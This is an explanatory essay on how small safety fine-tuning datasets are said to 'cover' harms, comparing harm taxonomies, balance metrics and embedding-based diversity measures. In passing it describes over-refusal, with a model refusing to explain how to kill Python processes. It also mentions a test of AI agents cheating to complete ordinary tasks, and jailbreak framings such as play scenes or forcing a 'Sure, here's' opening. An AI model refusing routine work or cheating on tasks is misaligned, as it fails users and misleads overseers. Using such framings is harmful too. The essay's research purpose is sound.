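# What it means for a small safety dataset to cover the space of harms

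## Safety datasets and the meanings of coverage

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It gets most of its knowledge from a first stage of training on an enormous quantity of ordinary text, which does little to make it refuse a request for help with a burglary. Developers add this behaviour afterwards, partly by using a safety dataset, which pairs requests with the replies the model should give. Many of these datasets hold a few hundred or a few thousand examples, but nobody has counted the harmful requests a person might make.

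Researchers and developers often call small safety datasets broad or diverse, and say this breadth is what makes them work. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), a paper on keeping models safe through later training, makes the typical claim that "broad coverage, not just volume, is critical". Coverage here means how much of the space of possible harms a dataset represents. The word is vague until someone specifies what that space is and what counts as representing part of it, and people who use it mean several different things.

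### What is in the data, and how a model learns from it

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, built one of the first open datasets of this kind. They drew 2,000 questions at random from a set that hired workers had written to provoke an earlier model. They used GPT-3.5-turbo, a commercial model, to turn each question into an instruction and write a safe reply, then reviewed the replies by hand. For example, "How do I break into a house?" became an instruction to give a step-by-step guide to doing so. The reply is a refusal that mentions the law and offers help with something legal.

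*Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) uses two datasets with different kinds of replies. One pairs each of about 5,000 harmful instructions with a plain refusal. In the other, the safe reply comes after a written-out chain of reasoning about why the request is harmful.

Open data of either sort is scarce. In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets and found that 112 existed only for testing models, while six consisted of good exchanges made for training. Developers therefore borrow from existing collections. The first training stage in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) uses 1,000 requests, with 400 from one collection and 300 from each of two others.

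Supervised fine-tuning is one of two kinds of training that matter here. The developer gives the model a request followed by a good reply, and adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to make each piece of that reply more probable. Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the model learns from the replies. The request is usually left out of the calculation, so the model gets no practice in composing questions about burglary. The requests determine the situations in which the model practises giving the replies.

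Preference training uses a better and a worse reply to each request, such as the refusal and the guide for the burglary request. In the older version, a second model learns from many such pairs to score replies, and the developer then trains the language model to produce replies that score highly. A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a scoring model. It widens the gap in probability between the better and worse replies, relative to a frozen copy of the model from before this training. Both methods use examples of what to avoid, which supervised fine-tuning lacks.

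Developers often use both, starting with supervised fine-tuning. They seldom train on safety examples alone. Bianchi and colleagues, for example, mixed between 100 and 2,000 safety examples into 20,000 general instructions.

### The measures

The harmful response rate is the share of plain harmful requests to which a model gives a harmful answer. The attack success rate is the share of adversarial attempts that get a harmful answer. An adversarial attempt disguises the request, for instance as a scene in a play, or adds text that pushes the model to open its answer with "Sure, here's". Some papers use these terms more loosely. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, apply "attack success rate" to undisguised requests too, and *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) calls the share of harmful answers the "unsafe rate".

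Both rates depend on the model, the requests somebody chose, and which answers a person or program counted as harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability that is defined only after the tester has fixed the attackers' goals, the conditions they work under and what counts as success. A difference in the number of tries is enough to make a comparison misleading. Suppose each try against a model has a 2% chance of success, independent of the others. A tester who makes one try per request will report about 2%. A tester who makes fifty and counts the request as broken if any of them works will report $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%, for the same model.

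Over-refusal is the opposite fault, in which a model refuses harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Lambert gives the example of Claude 2.1, a 2023 model, which declined to explain how to kill all Python processes on a server, a routine task that means stopping every running Python program. A model that refuses everything has a harmful response rate of zero, so the rate means little without a figure for over-refusal.

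An embedding is a list of numbers representing a text, computed so that texts with similar meaning lie close together. The usual way to compare two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which multiplies the matching entries, adds up the products and divides by the two lengths. It is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they stand at right angles. With lists of only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) have a similarity of 0. Real embeddings run to hundreds or thousands of numbers, and two embedding programs can give quite different similarities for the same pair of texts. A value of 0.8 therefore has no fixed meaning.

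Distribution shift is a difference between the kinds of request a model is trained on and those it receives in testing or use. Researchers measure its effect with a held-out test, which uses requests kept out of training. These tests vary widely in how strictly they separate test requests from training requests. Neuwinger and colleagues expanded 2,500 harmful requests into many variants across 44 languages, then assigned 2,000 of the originals, with all their variants, to training and the other 500 to testing. If they had split the variants at random instead, many of the test requests would have been rewordings of training requests.

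A stricter test holds out a whole category of harm, such as self-harm, from the training data. Some tests fall in between. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) tests image generators on 21 harmful concepts that never occur in training but all belong to seven categories that do.

### One set of 1,000 examples and four claims about it

A hypothetical team writes 1,000 harmful requests and a good reply to each. There are 100 requests for each of ten harm categories the team chose itself, including fraud, self-harm and illegal weapons. Every request is a single message in English, with its purpose stated openly. The team announces that the dataset covers the harms.

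Coverage may mean that every item on the list has an example. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) gives a similar definition of coverage in its strong form: at least one observation from each relevant part of a population. It contrasts this with a miniature, a sample that keeps the population's proportions. The imagined set would be a miniature only if a tenth of the world's harmful requests concerned weapons. Failing to match those proportions matters little, since a rare harm can be the gravest one. A miniature is probably unattainable anyway, because the distribution of next year's harmful requests is unknown, and *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) notes that nobody can show a sample to be representative of a population whose distribution is unknown.

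The team might instead mean that every possible harmful request is similar to at least one example in the dataset. This definition does not use the list. To test it, the team computes an embedding for each of the 1,000 requests, picks a threshold, say a cosine similarity of 0.7, and looks for harmful requests whose similarity to every example is below that threshold. It cannot check every possible request, so it checks a large sample and hopes the sample is varied enough.

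A third possible claim, for a team that has already trained a model on the dataset, is that testers can no longer find new failures through red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a model produce harmful output. The strength of this claim depends on the testing. An afternoon's work by three colleagues who speak only English supports a much weaker claim than a month's work by a hundred strangers with attack software.

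The most ambitious meaning of coverage is that the trained model behaves safely on harms the set does not include. To test this, the team would remove the 100 self-harm examples, train on the remaining 900, and measure how often the model responds harmfully to self-harm requests.

One of these claims can easily be true while another is false. Suppose that all 100 fraud examples are about email, such as phishing messages and fake invoices, and someone asks for a telephone script in which the caller poses as a grandson who needs bail money. By the list, the set is complete, because fraud is on the list and has its examples. But the nearest of the 1,000 examples has a similarity of only 0.5 to the telephone script, so by the distance test the set has a hole.

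A set can also pass the distance test while missing a category on the list. Suppose the team adds election interference as an eleventh category but writes no examples for it. A request for an email telling voters that their polling station has moved may still have a similarity of 0.8 to an example already in the set, a request for an email telling a firm's customers that its bank account has changed. If other election requests also have neighbours this close, the distance test won't reveal a gap.

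The trained model's behavior can contradict both verdicts. It might refuse the grandson script because it learned something general from the other refusals about cheating people out of money. It might also write a phishing email almost identical to one in its training data because the request was framed as a scene in a play. Red teaming would catch that failure if a tester thought to frame a request that way.

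*A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (Estève, de Marneffe and Melnik, 2025) describes diversity along three dimensions: variety (how many kinds there are), balance (how evenly the items are spread among them) and disparity (how different the kinds are from one another). The imagined set has ten kinds in perfect balance, but counting categories cannot show that the hundred fraud examples are nearly identical.

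### Coverage of the data and generalization of the model

A dataset can cover harms by having an example for every category, or by leaving no request far from an example. Both are properties of the data, so anyone with the files can check them before training starts. Safe behaviour on harms absent from the set, usually called generalization, is a property of the trained model. It depends on the requests in the set, but also on the replies, the training method and what the model had already learned. Two models trained on the same 1,000 examples therefore have the same data coverage but may behave quite differently on self-harm.

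Red teaming measures an outcome, because testers attack a model, but developers also add the results to their training data. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, for example, takes 800 of the harmful requests for its second training stage from an automated attack on the researchers' own model. After a few rounds of this, a lack of new failures, which is only indirect evidence about the dataset, can start to look like direct evidence.

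The dispute is about how far generalization depends on coverage. If a model behaves safely only on inputs similar to its training data, then any gap in the data leaves a gap in its safe behaviour, and 1,000 examples seem far too few. If the model already knows from earlier training what fraud and self-harm are, and only has to learn how to respond to them, a small and uneven set might be enough. The answer could also depend on the kind of gap, since a model might extend its refusals to a new topic but not to a new language.

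Using one word for both properties hides this question, because readers can then mistake a count of categories for a finding about safety. Similar confusion occurs outside safety research. In *Position*, Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024) examined 135 image and text datasets whose creators presented them as more diverse, and found that the creators often failed to make clear what they meant by diversity. Some treated size as diversity. Zhao and colleagues are surely right to recommend that creators define the term first, then collect data to fit the definition, and then check whether the data fit.

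### Why developers like small sets

Safety datasets are small partly because they are expensive to make. Lambert puts a smaller contract for human preference data at around $500,000. Models can now write most example replies cheaply, but this helps less with safety data than with other kinds. As Neuwinger and colleagues note, a well-behaved model tends to refuse to write, translate or paraphrase harmful requests, and native speakers willing to do this work are expensive and slow to recruit. Someone also has to decide what a good reply to a suicidal message is, and that person should probably be a clinician.

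A second attraction is that a small set should do less damage to the model's other abilities. All training acts on the same parameters, so adjustments that make a refusal more probable can also disturb how the model writes code or answers medical questions, and a long diet of refusals invites over-refusal. A few hundred safety examples among 20,000 ordinary ones limit the exposure. (A developer who runs through the small set twenty times gives some of that advantage back.)

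A small dataset is also easier to inspect. At three minutes an example, one person can read all 1,000 examples in 50 hours and argue with colleagues about every doubtful reply. Neuwinger and colleagues expanded 2,500 source requests into 1.8 million prompts, which would take about 90,000 hours, or 45 working years, to read at the same pace. They used other models as judges and collected 600 judgments from human experts as a check. Because the 1.8 million prompts are variations on the 2,500 requests, their number is little evidence of how many distinct harms the dataset contains.

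Reading every example in a dataset is a good way to find bad replies, but it works less well for finding missing requests. Someone who reads the hundred fraud examples won't notice that all of them are about email unless that reader thinks of telephone fraud.

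## Coverage as a full list of harm categories

Someone checking a dataset for missing requests needs to know what should be in it. They can use a harm taxonomy, which is an organised list of harm categories, often with several levels. For example, telephone scams might belong to fraud, and fraud to economic harm. By this standard, a safety dataset is complete when every category has examples.

### Why use a list

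The main advantage of defining coverage by a list of harm categories is that outsiders can check the claim by counting the examples in each category. If a category has too few, the developer knows what kind to write next.

*AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) audited three well-known sets of harmful test requests in this way, matching each against 45 risk categories based on laws and company policies. HEx-PHI covered 23 of the categories, HarmBench covered 12, and SALAD-Bench, which merges eight earlier collections, covered 32. None of the three covered nonconsensual nudity, attempts to discourage people from voting, or automated decision-making, even though European, American and Chinese rules all mention the last of these. An example of automated decision-making is a bank employee asking a chatbot to decide whether a named customer should get a loan. These were test sets,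 but the same audit works on training data.

A list also makes it easier to check a dataset against legal requirements. China's security requirements for generative AI services, for example, list 31 risks that providers must address. A provider can show a regulator the examples for each risk, which would be hard to do with an average similarity score.

Models also fail unevenly across categories, sometimes very narrow ones. When Zeng and colleagues tested 22 models in 2024, nearly all refused to write hate speech about people's age, but many would write it about people's occupation or genetic information. The models also refused requests about cutting less often than requests about suicide or eating disorders. A developer whose list had only the broad categories "hate speech" and "self-harm" would have had no reason to look for either weakness.

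### Building AIR 2024

The 45 categories in that audit come from the AIR 2024 taxonomy, which a largely overlapping team presented in *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024). The team started from documents that restrict what people may do with AI, whereas most earlier taxonomies started from the research literature. It used 24 policies: eight from governments in the European Union, the United States and mainland China, and 16 from nine AI developers. It left out companies such as Microsoft and Amazon because it considered their rules too general to add anything.

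The researchers read every line of these documents and extracted each risk they found. OpenAI's policy, for instance, prohibited tailored legal, medical or financial advice without review by a qualified professional. Google's rules for its Gemma models prohibited the unlicensed practice of any profession, and mentioned accounting and government services as well. The researchers recorded legal, medical and financial advice as risks the two companies shared, and made separate categories for accounting and government services, which only Google named. They did all this by hand because a language model might have added risks that no document contained.

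The researchers then grouped the risks into four levels, from the bottom up. Legal advice, one of 314 categories at the lowest level, went into "advice in heavily regulated industries", one of 45 at the third level. That category belongs to "operational misuses", one of 16 at the second level, which belongs to "system and operational risks", one of four at the top.

Pooling the documents showed what individual policies left out. The team divided harassment into 11 kinds, from bullying to publishing someone's private details. No company's policy listed more than six of them. None of the companies mentioned harm to workers, such as undue surveillance, although President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI did.

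The total of 314, however, depends on where the team chose to stop dividing categories. For privacy, it combined every kind of violation with every kind of sensitive data, which produced 72 categories. For discrimination, it combined every discriminatory activity with each of 20 protected characteristics, which produced another 60, so these two topics account for 132 of the 314. If the team had counted each topic as one category, the total would have been 184. If it had instead combined every kind of fraud with every kind of victim, the total would have been far higher. Such combinations can still be useful, as the hate speech results suggest.

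### Three shorter lists

Most lists are much shorter. MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium that runs AI benchmarks, uses 12 hazard categories in AILuminate, its safety test for chatbots:

- five physical hazards: indiscriminate weapons such as nerve gas, violent crimes, sex crimes, the sexual exploitation of children, and suicide or self-harm
- five nonphysical hazards: nonviolent crimes such as fraud and hacking, hate, defamation, and violations of privacy or of intellectual property
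- two hazards that depend on the context: sexual content, and specialised advice, meaning advice on medicine, law, finance or elections without a disclaimer

BeaverTails, a 2023 dataset of questions and answers with safety labels, has 14 categories. HEx-PHI, from the same year, has 11, based on the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta. The totals are close, but the lists divide harm quite differently.

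| What the user asks for | MLCommons | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer virus | Nonviolent crimes | No category of its own | Malware |
| A way to hurt a neighbour's dog | Violent crimes | Animal abuse | No category of its own |
| A plan for investing their savings | Specialised advice | No category of its own | Tailored financial advice |
| The full text of a novel under copyright | Intellectual property | No category of its own | No category of its own |
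| A campaign leaflet aimed at one group of voters | No category of its own | Controversial topics, politics | Political campaigning |

A dataset could therefore have examples for all 14 BeaverTails categories and nothing on financial advice or copyright. Covering "every category" means little unless the developer names the list they come from. Ai2's *Risks & Harms Taxonomy Resources for Foundation Models* catalogues 26 resources of this kind.

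More recent lists differ just as much in size. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares eight earlier safety datasets that combine images and text. The datasets' taxonomies had 4 to 15 main categories, and those with subcategories had 9 to 60 of them.

### Lists made from other lists

The taxonomy that Wang and colleagues made for their own dataset has 15 categories and 55 subcategories. *HarmProfile* (2026), published the same month, has 15 and 57. This similarity may not mean that researchers have now found most harms.

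Lists of harm categories can overlap because they share sources. Wang and colleagues started from the taxonomy of an earlier dataset, SPA-VL, and added risks from three more sources, one of them an image version of BeaverTails. SPA-VL's taxonomy combines SALAD-Bench, some research taxonomies, the policies of the major AI companies and the categories of Llama Guard, a family of safety classifiers from Meta. The categories in SALAD-Bench come from a research taxonomy and the policies of OpenAI and Meta. HEx-PHI and AIR 2024 also draw on those companies' policies. A prohibition in OpenAI's policy can therefore appear in four taxonomies without four groups having identified the harm independently.

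Convenience encourages this borrowing. *AprielGuard* (2025), a safety classifier, adopted the 16 categories of SALAD-Bench partly with the availability of test data in mind. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) tests Arabic models on the 12 MLCommons categories for compatibility with other work. Both choices are reasonable, since a private list makes results hard to compare, but they steer attention towards harms that somebody has already tested. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers had published 102 safety datasets since 2018, but that by March 2024 developers had used only 12 of them to evaluate leading models.

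A method ecologists use to estimate animal populations can also estimate the total number of harms from two lists, if the lists are independent. Suppose two teams each list 20 harms without consulting each other, and 16 harms appear on both lists. Each team has found 80% of what the other found, so a fair guess is that each has found about 80% of all the harms. That would put the total at 25, of which the two lists together have 24. If the second team had copied 16 harms from the first, the overlap would be the same but would not be evidence of the total. Even without copying, the method underestimates the total when some harms are much easier to think of than others, because both teams will list the obvious ones and miss the same obscure ones. Harm taxonomies probably have both problems.

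### Counting examples and measuring balance

Once a developer has settled on a list, two simple measures describe how well a dataset fills it. The first is the share of categories with at least $k$ examples. If the list has $K$ categories and $n_c$ is the number of examples in category $c$, the share is

$$S_k = \frac{\text{number of categories with } n_c \ge k}{K}.$$

The second is normalised entropy, which measures how evenly the examples are spread. With $p_c$ as the fraction of all examples that fall in category $c$, it is

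$$H = \frac{-\sum_{c=1}^{K} p_c \log p_c}{\log K}.$$

An empty category adds nothing to the sum. After dividing by $\log K$, the result is 1 when every category has the same number of examples and 0 when one category has them all.

If 100 requests are split evenly among four categories, with 25 in each, $H$ is 1. If the split is 85, 5, 5 and 5, the numerator is about 0.588 (using natural logarithms), and dividing by $\log 4$, or 1.386, gives 0.42. Both sets have examples in every category.

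| Requests in each category | Share with at least 1 | Share with at least 10 | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 85, 5, 5, 5 | 100% | 25% | 0.42 |
| 34, 33, 33, 0 | 75% | 75% | 0.79 |

Entropy ranks the set with a missing category above the lopsided set that has all four. Few people would agree with that ranking if the missing category were biological weapons. Entropy measures balance, which is useful, but the first measure is closer to what people mean by coverage. Its weakness is the choice of $k$. Five examples may be plenty for a harm the model already recognises and far too few for one that depends on subtle distinctions, so using the same $k$ for every category is a rough convention.

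Both measures also depend on the length of the list. If a team spreads 1,000 examples evenly, each of the 12 MLCommons categories gets about 83, while each of the 314 AIR 2024 categories gets three or four. With $k = 1$, the dataset scores 100% on either list. With $k = 5$, it still scores 100% on the MLCommons list but 0% on the AIR 2024 list, because no category there has five examples. Reaching five in every AIR 2024 category would take 1,570 examples. A set of 300, which some developers consider enough, is too small to provide even one for each.

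An even spread also takes planning. If the team drew its 1,000 examples at random from a pool in which all 314 categories were equally common, about 13 categories would end up with no examples. In real pools some categories are much rarer than others, so the number would be higher. AIR-Bench, the test set that Zeng and colleagues built on this taxonomy, avoids this by generating requests category by category. Its 5,694 requests average about 18 per category, but many are rewordings of others in unusual dialects or with an appeal to authority.

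Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Benchmarking*, used entropy to decide which examples to include in the first place. Their system, published in January 2026, builds tests for models that handle both images and text. Four AI agents clean the raw data, generate pairs of images and questions, alter them, and select the best 4,000. The last agent picks one pair at a time and scores each candidate partly on diversity. Half of the diversity score is the gain in normalised entropy from adding the candidate $s$ to the selected set $D$,

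$$\Delta H = \frac{H'(D \cup \{s\}) - H'(D)}{\log K},$$

where $H'$ is the entropy before normalisation. The other half is the candidate's distance, in terms of embeddings, from the most similar pair already in the set.

The trouble with this formula is that the entropy gain shrinks as the set grows. In the lopsided set of 100 requests above, one more request in a thin category raises normalised entropy by about 0.017. In a set of 4,000 with the same proportions, it raises it by about 0.0004. Embedding distances don't shrink nearly as fast, so category balance soon has almost no influence on which pair the agent picks. The reported scores fit this reading. On a scale of 0 to 100, the six benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues compared scored between 78 and 83 for diversity, and removing the selection agent altogether lowered their own benchmark's score only from 83.1 to 82.8. A developer who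 cares about balance would do better to set a quota for each category. (Sampling evenly by category is also a way to train models, though whether it makes them safer is a separate matter.)

### Overlapping categories and doubtful labels

These measures assume that each example belongs to one category and is labeled correctly. A request for help breaking into a colleague's email account and publishing the contents involves cybercrime, a violation of privacy and perhaps harassment. A developer who labels it only as cybercrime undercounts the privacy examples in the dataset.

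One remedy is to allow several labels per example. BeaverTails let annotators assign an exchange to more than one of its 14 categories. This describes each example better but raises the category counts. A set of 400 examples with three labels each has the same total count as 1,200 examples with one label each, so a developer who reports only the count per category can make a small set look large. To compute entropy, the developer also has to divide each category's count by the total number of labels instead of the number of examples, or the fractions will add up to more than 1.

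When categories from two different lists overlap, researchers use a crosswalk, a table that matches the categories of one list to those of the other. *DANGERLENS* (2026) uses one to merge the categories of several benchmarks into eight broad types of harm. Each request's old category determines its new one, and nobody rereads the requests. This method is quick and easy for others to check, but it doesn't correct requests that were already mislabeled.

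A crosswalk also depends on its makers' judgment. The *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026) includes one between the risks in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the hazards in AILuminate. It sensibly pairs chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks with indiscriminate weapons. But it pairs cyber offence with intellectual property and privacy, and harmful manipulation with nonviolent crimes, although the MLCommons definition of nonviolent crimes includes hacking. A developer who had correctly filed a hundred hacking requests under nonviolent crimes would, using this table, count them as a hundred examples of manipulation and none of cyber offence. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026) proposes using language models to compare policy documents through a shared list of topics, and checks how far different models agree with one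 another and with people. The same checks would be useful for crosswalks between harm lists.

Labels can also be wrong when there is only one list. Wang and colleagues found that three safety classifiers often disagreed about whether a request was safe, which is a simpler question than which of 15 categories it belongs to. For images, they had two models choose the safety label and the category independently, and kept only the images on which both agreed. Reviewers who later checked 4,500 items from the dataset judged 94.3% correct. This is a good result, but the filter had already removed the images that were hardest to classify, probably including many on the border between two categories. The problem grows when researchers pool data from different projects, as a review of language gaps in safety research found with ten incompatible labelling schemes.

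Labeling errors matter most on long lists, where each category has few examples. If one label in ten is wrong, a category with 83 examples loses about eight and still has plenty. With only three examples per category, about 27% of categories would have at least one example that belongs elsewhere. The finer list shows more gaps, but its counts for each category are less reliable.

### Harms missing from the list

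A more serious problem is that a list built from policies records what institutions already worry about, and institutions change their minds for reasons unrelated to harm. Between 2023 and 2024, OpenAI removed the explicit entries on depictions of violence and military uses from its usage policy. A taxonomy based only on the newer version would have been shorter, even though the risks had not fallen. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that had led AIR 2024 to include harm to workers.

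Adding more institutions doesn't always make a list better. Chinese rules and company policies contributed categories such as subverting state power and damaging state interests, and AIR 2024 says that enforcing some of these amounts to censorship. A developer who supplied refusals for all 314 categories would train a model to refuse some political speech. Covering the full list shows only that the developer followed someone's decision about which categories count as harms.

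Lists of harms also tend to consist mostly of crimes. The AI Alliance, an association of companies and research institutions, describes the MLCommons taxonomy as focusing on activities that are usually illegal in most jurisdictions. This focus makes it easier for countries to agree on a list, but it leaves out much lawful harm, such as a chatbot encouraging a lonely teenager to depend on it. MLCommons also leaves out bias, because its AILuminate benchmark tests one request and one reply at a time, and bias may show only over a longer conversation or many conversations.

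Some harms don't fit a list of harmful requests. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, covers nine areas of risk and includes a test of how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. None of the 12 MLCommons categories describes this kind of cheating. It would be hard to represent in a safety dataset by adding another type of harmful request, because the user's request is harmless and the harm comes from how the model carries it out.

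Another way to build the list is to start from things that have gone wrong. Several research groups have done this with public databases of AI incidents, hoping to find harms that experts overlooked. Kong (2026) tested this on a small scale in *Child Safety in Generative AI*. Kong first drew up categories from five guides to the risks AI poses to children, published by psychologists and child safety organisations. Kong then searched two incident databases by keyword and found about 250 reports, of which 90 were relevant. Most of the relevant reports fitted the existing categories.

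This is some evidence that expert lists do better than their critics suggest, at least when the experts know the people at risk. It is weaker evidence that the list is complete, because incidents get into a database only when somebody notices and reports them, and Kong points out that the reported ones are often extreme. Mild harms that affect many children may be missing from both the list and the database.

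The second half of the study shows that classifiers built on a general list of harms can miss those on a specialised one. Kong used a language model to turn 13 incidents from education into 65 unsafe requests, more than half of them about cheating, and gave them to three versions of Llama Guard. The classifiers recognised only about half as unsafe. All three labelled a request for the answers to science questions before an exam as safe. The test is small, and it is reasonable to doubt whether cheating is a safety issue in the way that weapons and self-harm are. But whoever writes the list decides that, and a school might decide differently from a company that sells a general chatbot.

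One standard reply to the charge that a taxonomy is incomplete is to add a category called "other". AIR 2024 has "other unlawful or criminal activities", and every company policy in the study mentions something that belongs there. This makes the list complete by definition, since every crime has a place, but it makes the number of covered categories a weaker measure of coverage. A dataset with one example of ticket fraud would count as covering "other", including crimes nobody has thought of yet. The category is mainly useful as an early warning, because if it fills up with similar examples, the list probably needs a new entry.

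The other reply is to revise the list. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Mattson, 2024) described 13 hazards, but the benchmark tested only seven. Version 1.0 tested all 12 on its shorter list. Version 1.1 added French in February 2025 and still had 12 categories (insideHPC, *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities*, 2025). The AIR 2024 team also planned to update its list as policies changed. Revision is the better reply because it treats completeness as a claim about a particular time. A developer can say that a dataset covered version 1.1 of a named list, and others can check both the count and what has happened since. However, revision makes results from different versions harder to compare, which may be why established lists change slowly.

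Revising the harm categories won't fix gaps in language or wording, because a list of topics doesn't record either. In their review of open safety datasets, Röttger and colleagues found a clear shortage of data in languages other than English and of requests that resemble what real users write. A developer could add language and wording as further dimensions, much as AIR 2024 combines discriminatory activities with protected characteristics, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Twelve hazards in ten languages and five styles of wording make 600 combinations, so 1,000 examples would provide fewer than two for each on average.

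## Coverage as spread in embedding space

Measuring the distances between embeddings lets a developer find repetition and gaps in a dataset without a list of harms. If the embeddings of the hundred fraud examples about email are all close together, the examples repeat each other. If a harmful request is far from every example, the dataset has a gap there, even if nobody has a name for that harm.

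Repetition is common in safety data. *STAR-1* (2025), which built a small safety dataset for reasoning models, began by pooling 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 sources. After refinement, 40,961 unique instructions remained, less than 8% of the original pool.

Embedding measures are also quick to compute. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) embedded and clustered their data on a single processor in 15.5 milliseconds per request, or a little over four hours per million requests.

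### Measures and formulas

In the formulas below, $S$ is a dataset of $n$ requests and $d(x,y)$ is the distance between two of them, usually cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity.

**Self-BLEU** uses words instead of embeddings. It builds on BLEU, a score for machine translation that measures how many of a text's word sequences also occur in some reference texts. If $p_m$ is the share of the text's $m$-word sequences that occur there, then, leaving aside a penalty for short texts,

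$$\text{BLEU} = (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}.$$

Self-BLEU scores each request against all the others in the dataset and takes the average:

$$\text{Self-BLEU}(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x \in S} \text{BLEU}(x,\; S \setminus \{x\}).$$

A high BLEU score means that the requests reuse the same phrases. "How do I pick a lock?" and "How do I pick a pocket?" share five of six words, four of five word pairs, three of four triples and two of three four-word runs. This gives a BLEU of 0.76, although the questions concern different crimes. "Ways to open a door without its key" shares almost no words with the first question but asks for much the same thing.

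**Mean pairwise distance** is the average over all pairs of examples,

$$\bar d(S) = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(x_i,x_j),$$

or how different two examples picked at random are likely to be.

**Mean nearest-neighbour distance** considers only the closest other example to each one:

$$\text{NN}(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \min_{j \neq i} d(x_i,x_j).$$

A value near zero means that most examples have a near-duplicate in the dataset. Duplicating an example even once reduces the contribution of both copies to zero.

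**Covering radius** needs a second collection, a reference set $R$ that stands for the space the dataset should cover. It is the greatest distance from any point of the reference set to its nearest example:

$$r(S,R) = \max_{y \in R}\; \min_{x \in S}\; d(x,y).$$

A radius of 0.3 means that every request in the reference set has an example within 0.3 of it. The radius is the largest distance from any request to its nearest example, so one odd request can determine it. Some researchers use the sum or average of these distances instead.

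**The Vendi Score**, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted from ecology, estimates how many completely different examples a set is worth. It starts from a table $K$ of the similarities between all pairs, with 1 for each example's similarity to itself. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K/n$ describe how the set's variation divides among independent directions. They add up to 1, so they can go into the same entropy formula as the shares of harm categories:

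$$\text{VS}(S) = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big).$$

The Vendi Score is 1 for a hundred copies of one request and 100 for a hundred requests with no similarity to each other. This scale is easier to read than an average distance. If a set has ten equally common and unrelated kinds of request, the average distance between two random draws is 0.90. With twenty kinds, the average distance rises only to 0.95, while the Vendi Score doubles from 10 to 20. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds variants that are more sensitive to rare items or to duplicates. Those more sensitive to rare items suit harm better, since a rare harm may be the most serious.

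**Cluster counts** come from a program that sorts embeddings into groups. The usual one, k-means, places $k$ centres, assigns every request to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its group and repeats until little changes. The developer then counts how many groups have examples. To choose $k$, researchers often use the silhouette score. For one request it is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

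where $a$ is its average distance to its own group and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other group. The average over all requests is close to 1 when the groups are tight and far apart.

**The classifier two-sample test** compares two collections, such as the training requests and a set of test requests. A developer mixes them in equal numbers, trains a classifier on part of the mixture to tell which collection each request came from, and checks its accuracy on the rest. If the collections are alike, the accuracy should be about 50%. With 400 requests in the check, chance would move it by about 2.5 percentage points, so 60% is good evidence of a difference, though the difference may be only that one collection has longer sentences. A result near 50% could mean that the collections are alike or that the classifier is weak. Even if the collections do match, a trained model's good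 behaviour on those test requests is little evidence of how it will handle unfamiliar harms.

### Ten points on a line

These measures can rank two datasets differently. Suppose the space of harms is a line from 0 to 1, and two teams are each limited to ten examples. The first team puts five at 0 and five at 1, while the second spaces its ten evenly from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Five at each end | Ten evenly spaced |
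|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Mean nearest-neighbour distance | 0 | 0.11 |
| Covering radius | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Vendi Score (similarity = 1 − distance) | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Silhouette score with two clusters | 1.00 | 0.56 |

The first team's set is plainly worse, because it has only two distinct examples and a request at 0.5 is as far as possible from both. Yet mean pairwise distance, the most common of these measures, ranks it higher, because the easiest way to raise this average is to put examples at the extremes. Of the set's 45 pairs, 25 have one example at each end and are 1 apart, and the other 20 are 0 apart, so the mean is 25/45.

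The silhouette score is also higher for the first set, because five copies of the same point form the tightest possible cluster. The score measures how well groups separate, so a high score doesn't show that they cover the space.

The same failure occurs with real text. In *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025) built sets of 10,000 general instructions. Some sets contained only 100 distinct instructions, copied many times. With embeddings from LLaMA-3-8B, the mean cosine distance of these repetitive sets was 0.634, the same as for sets drawn at random from the whole pool. With embeddings from Qwen-2.5-7B, the repetitive sets scored slightly higher than the random ones.

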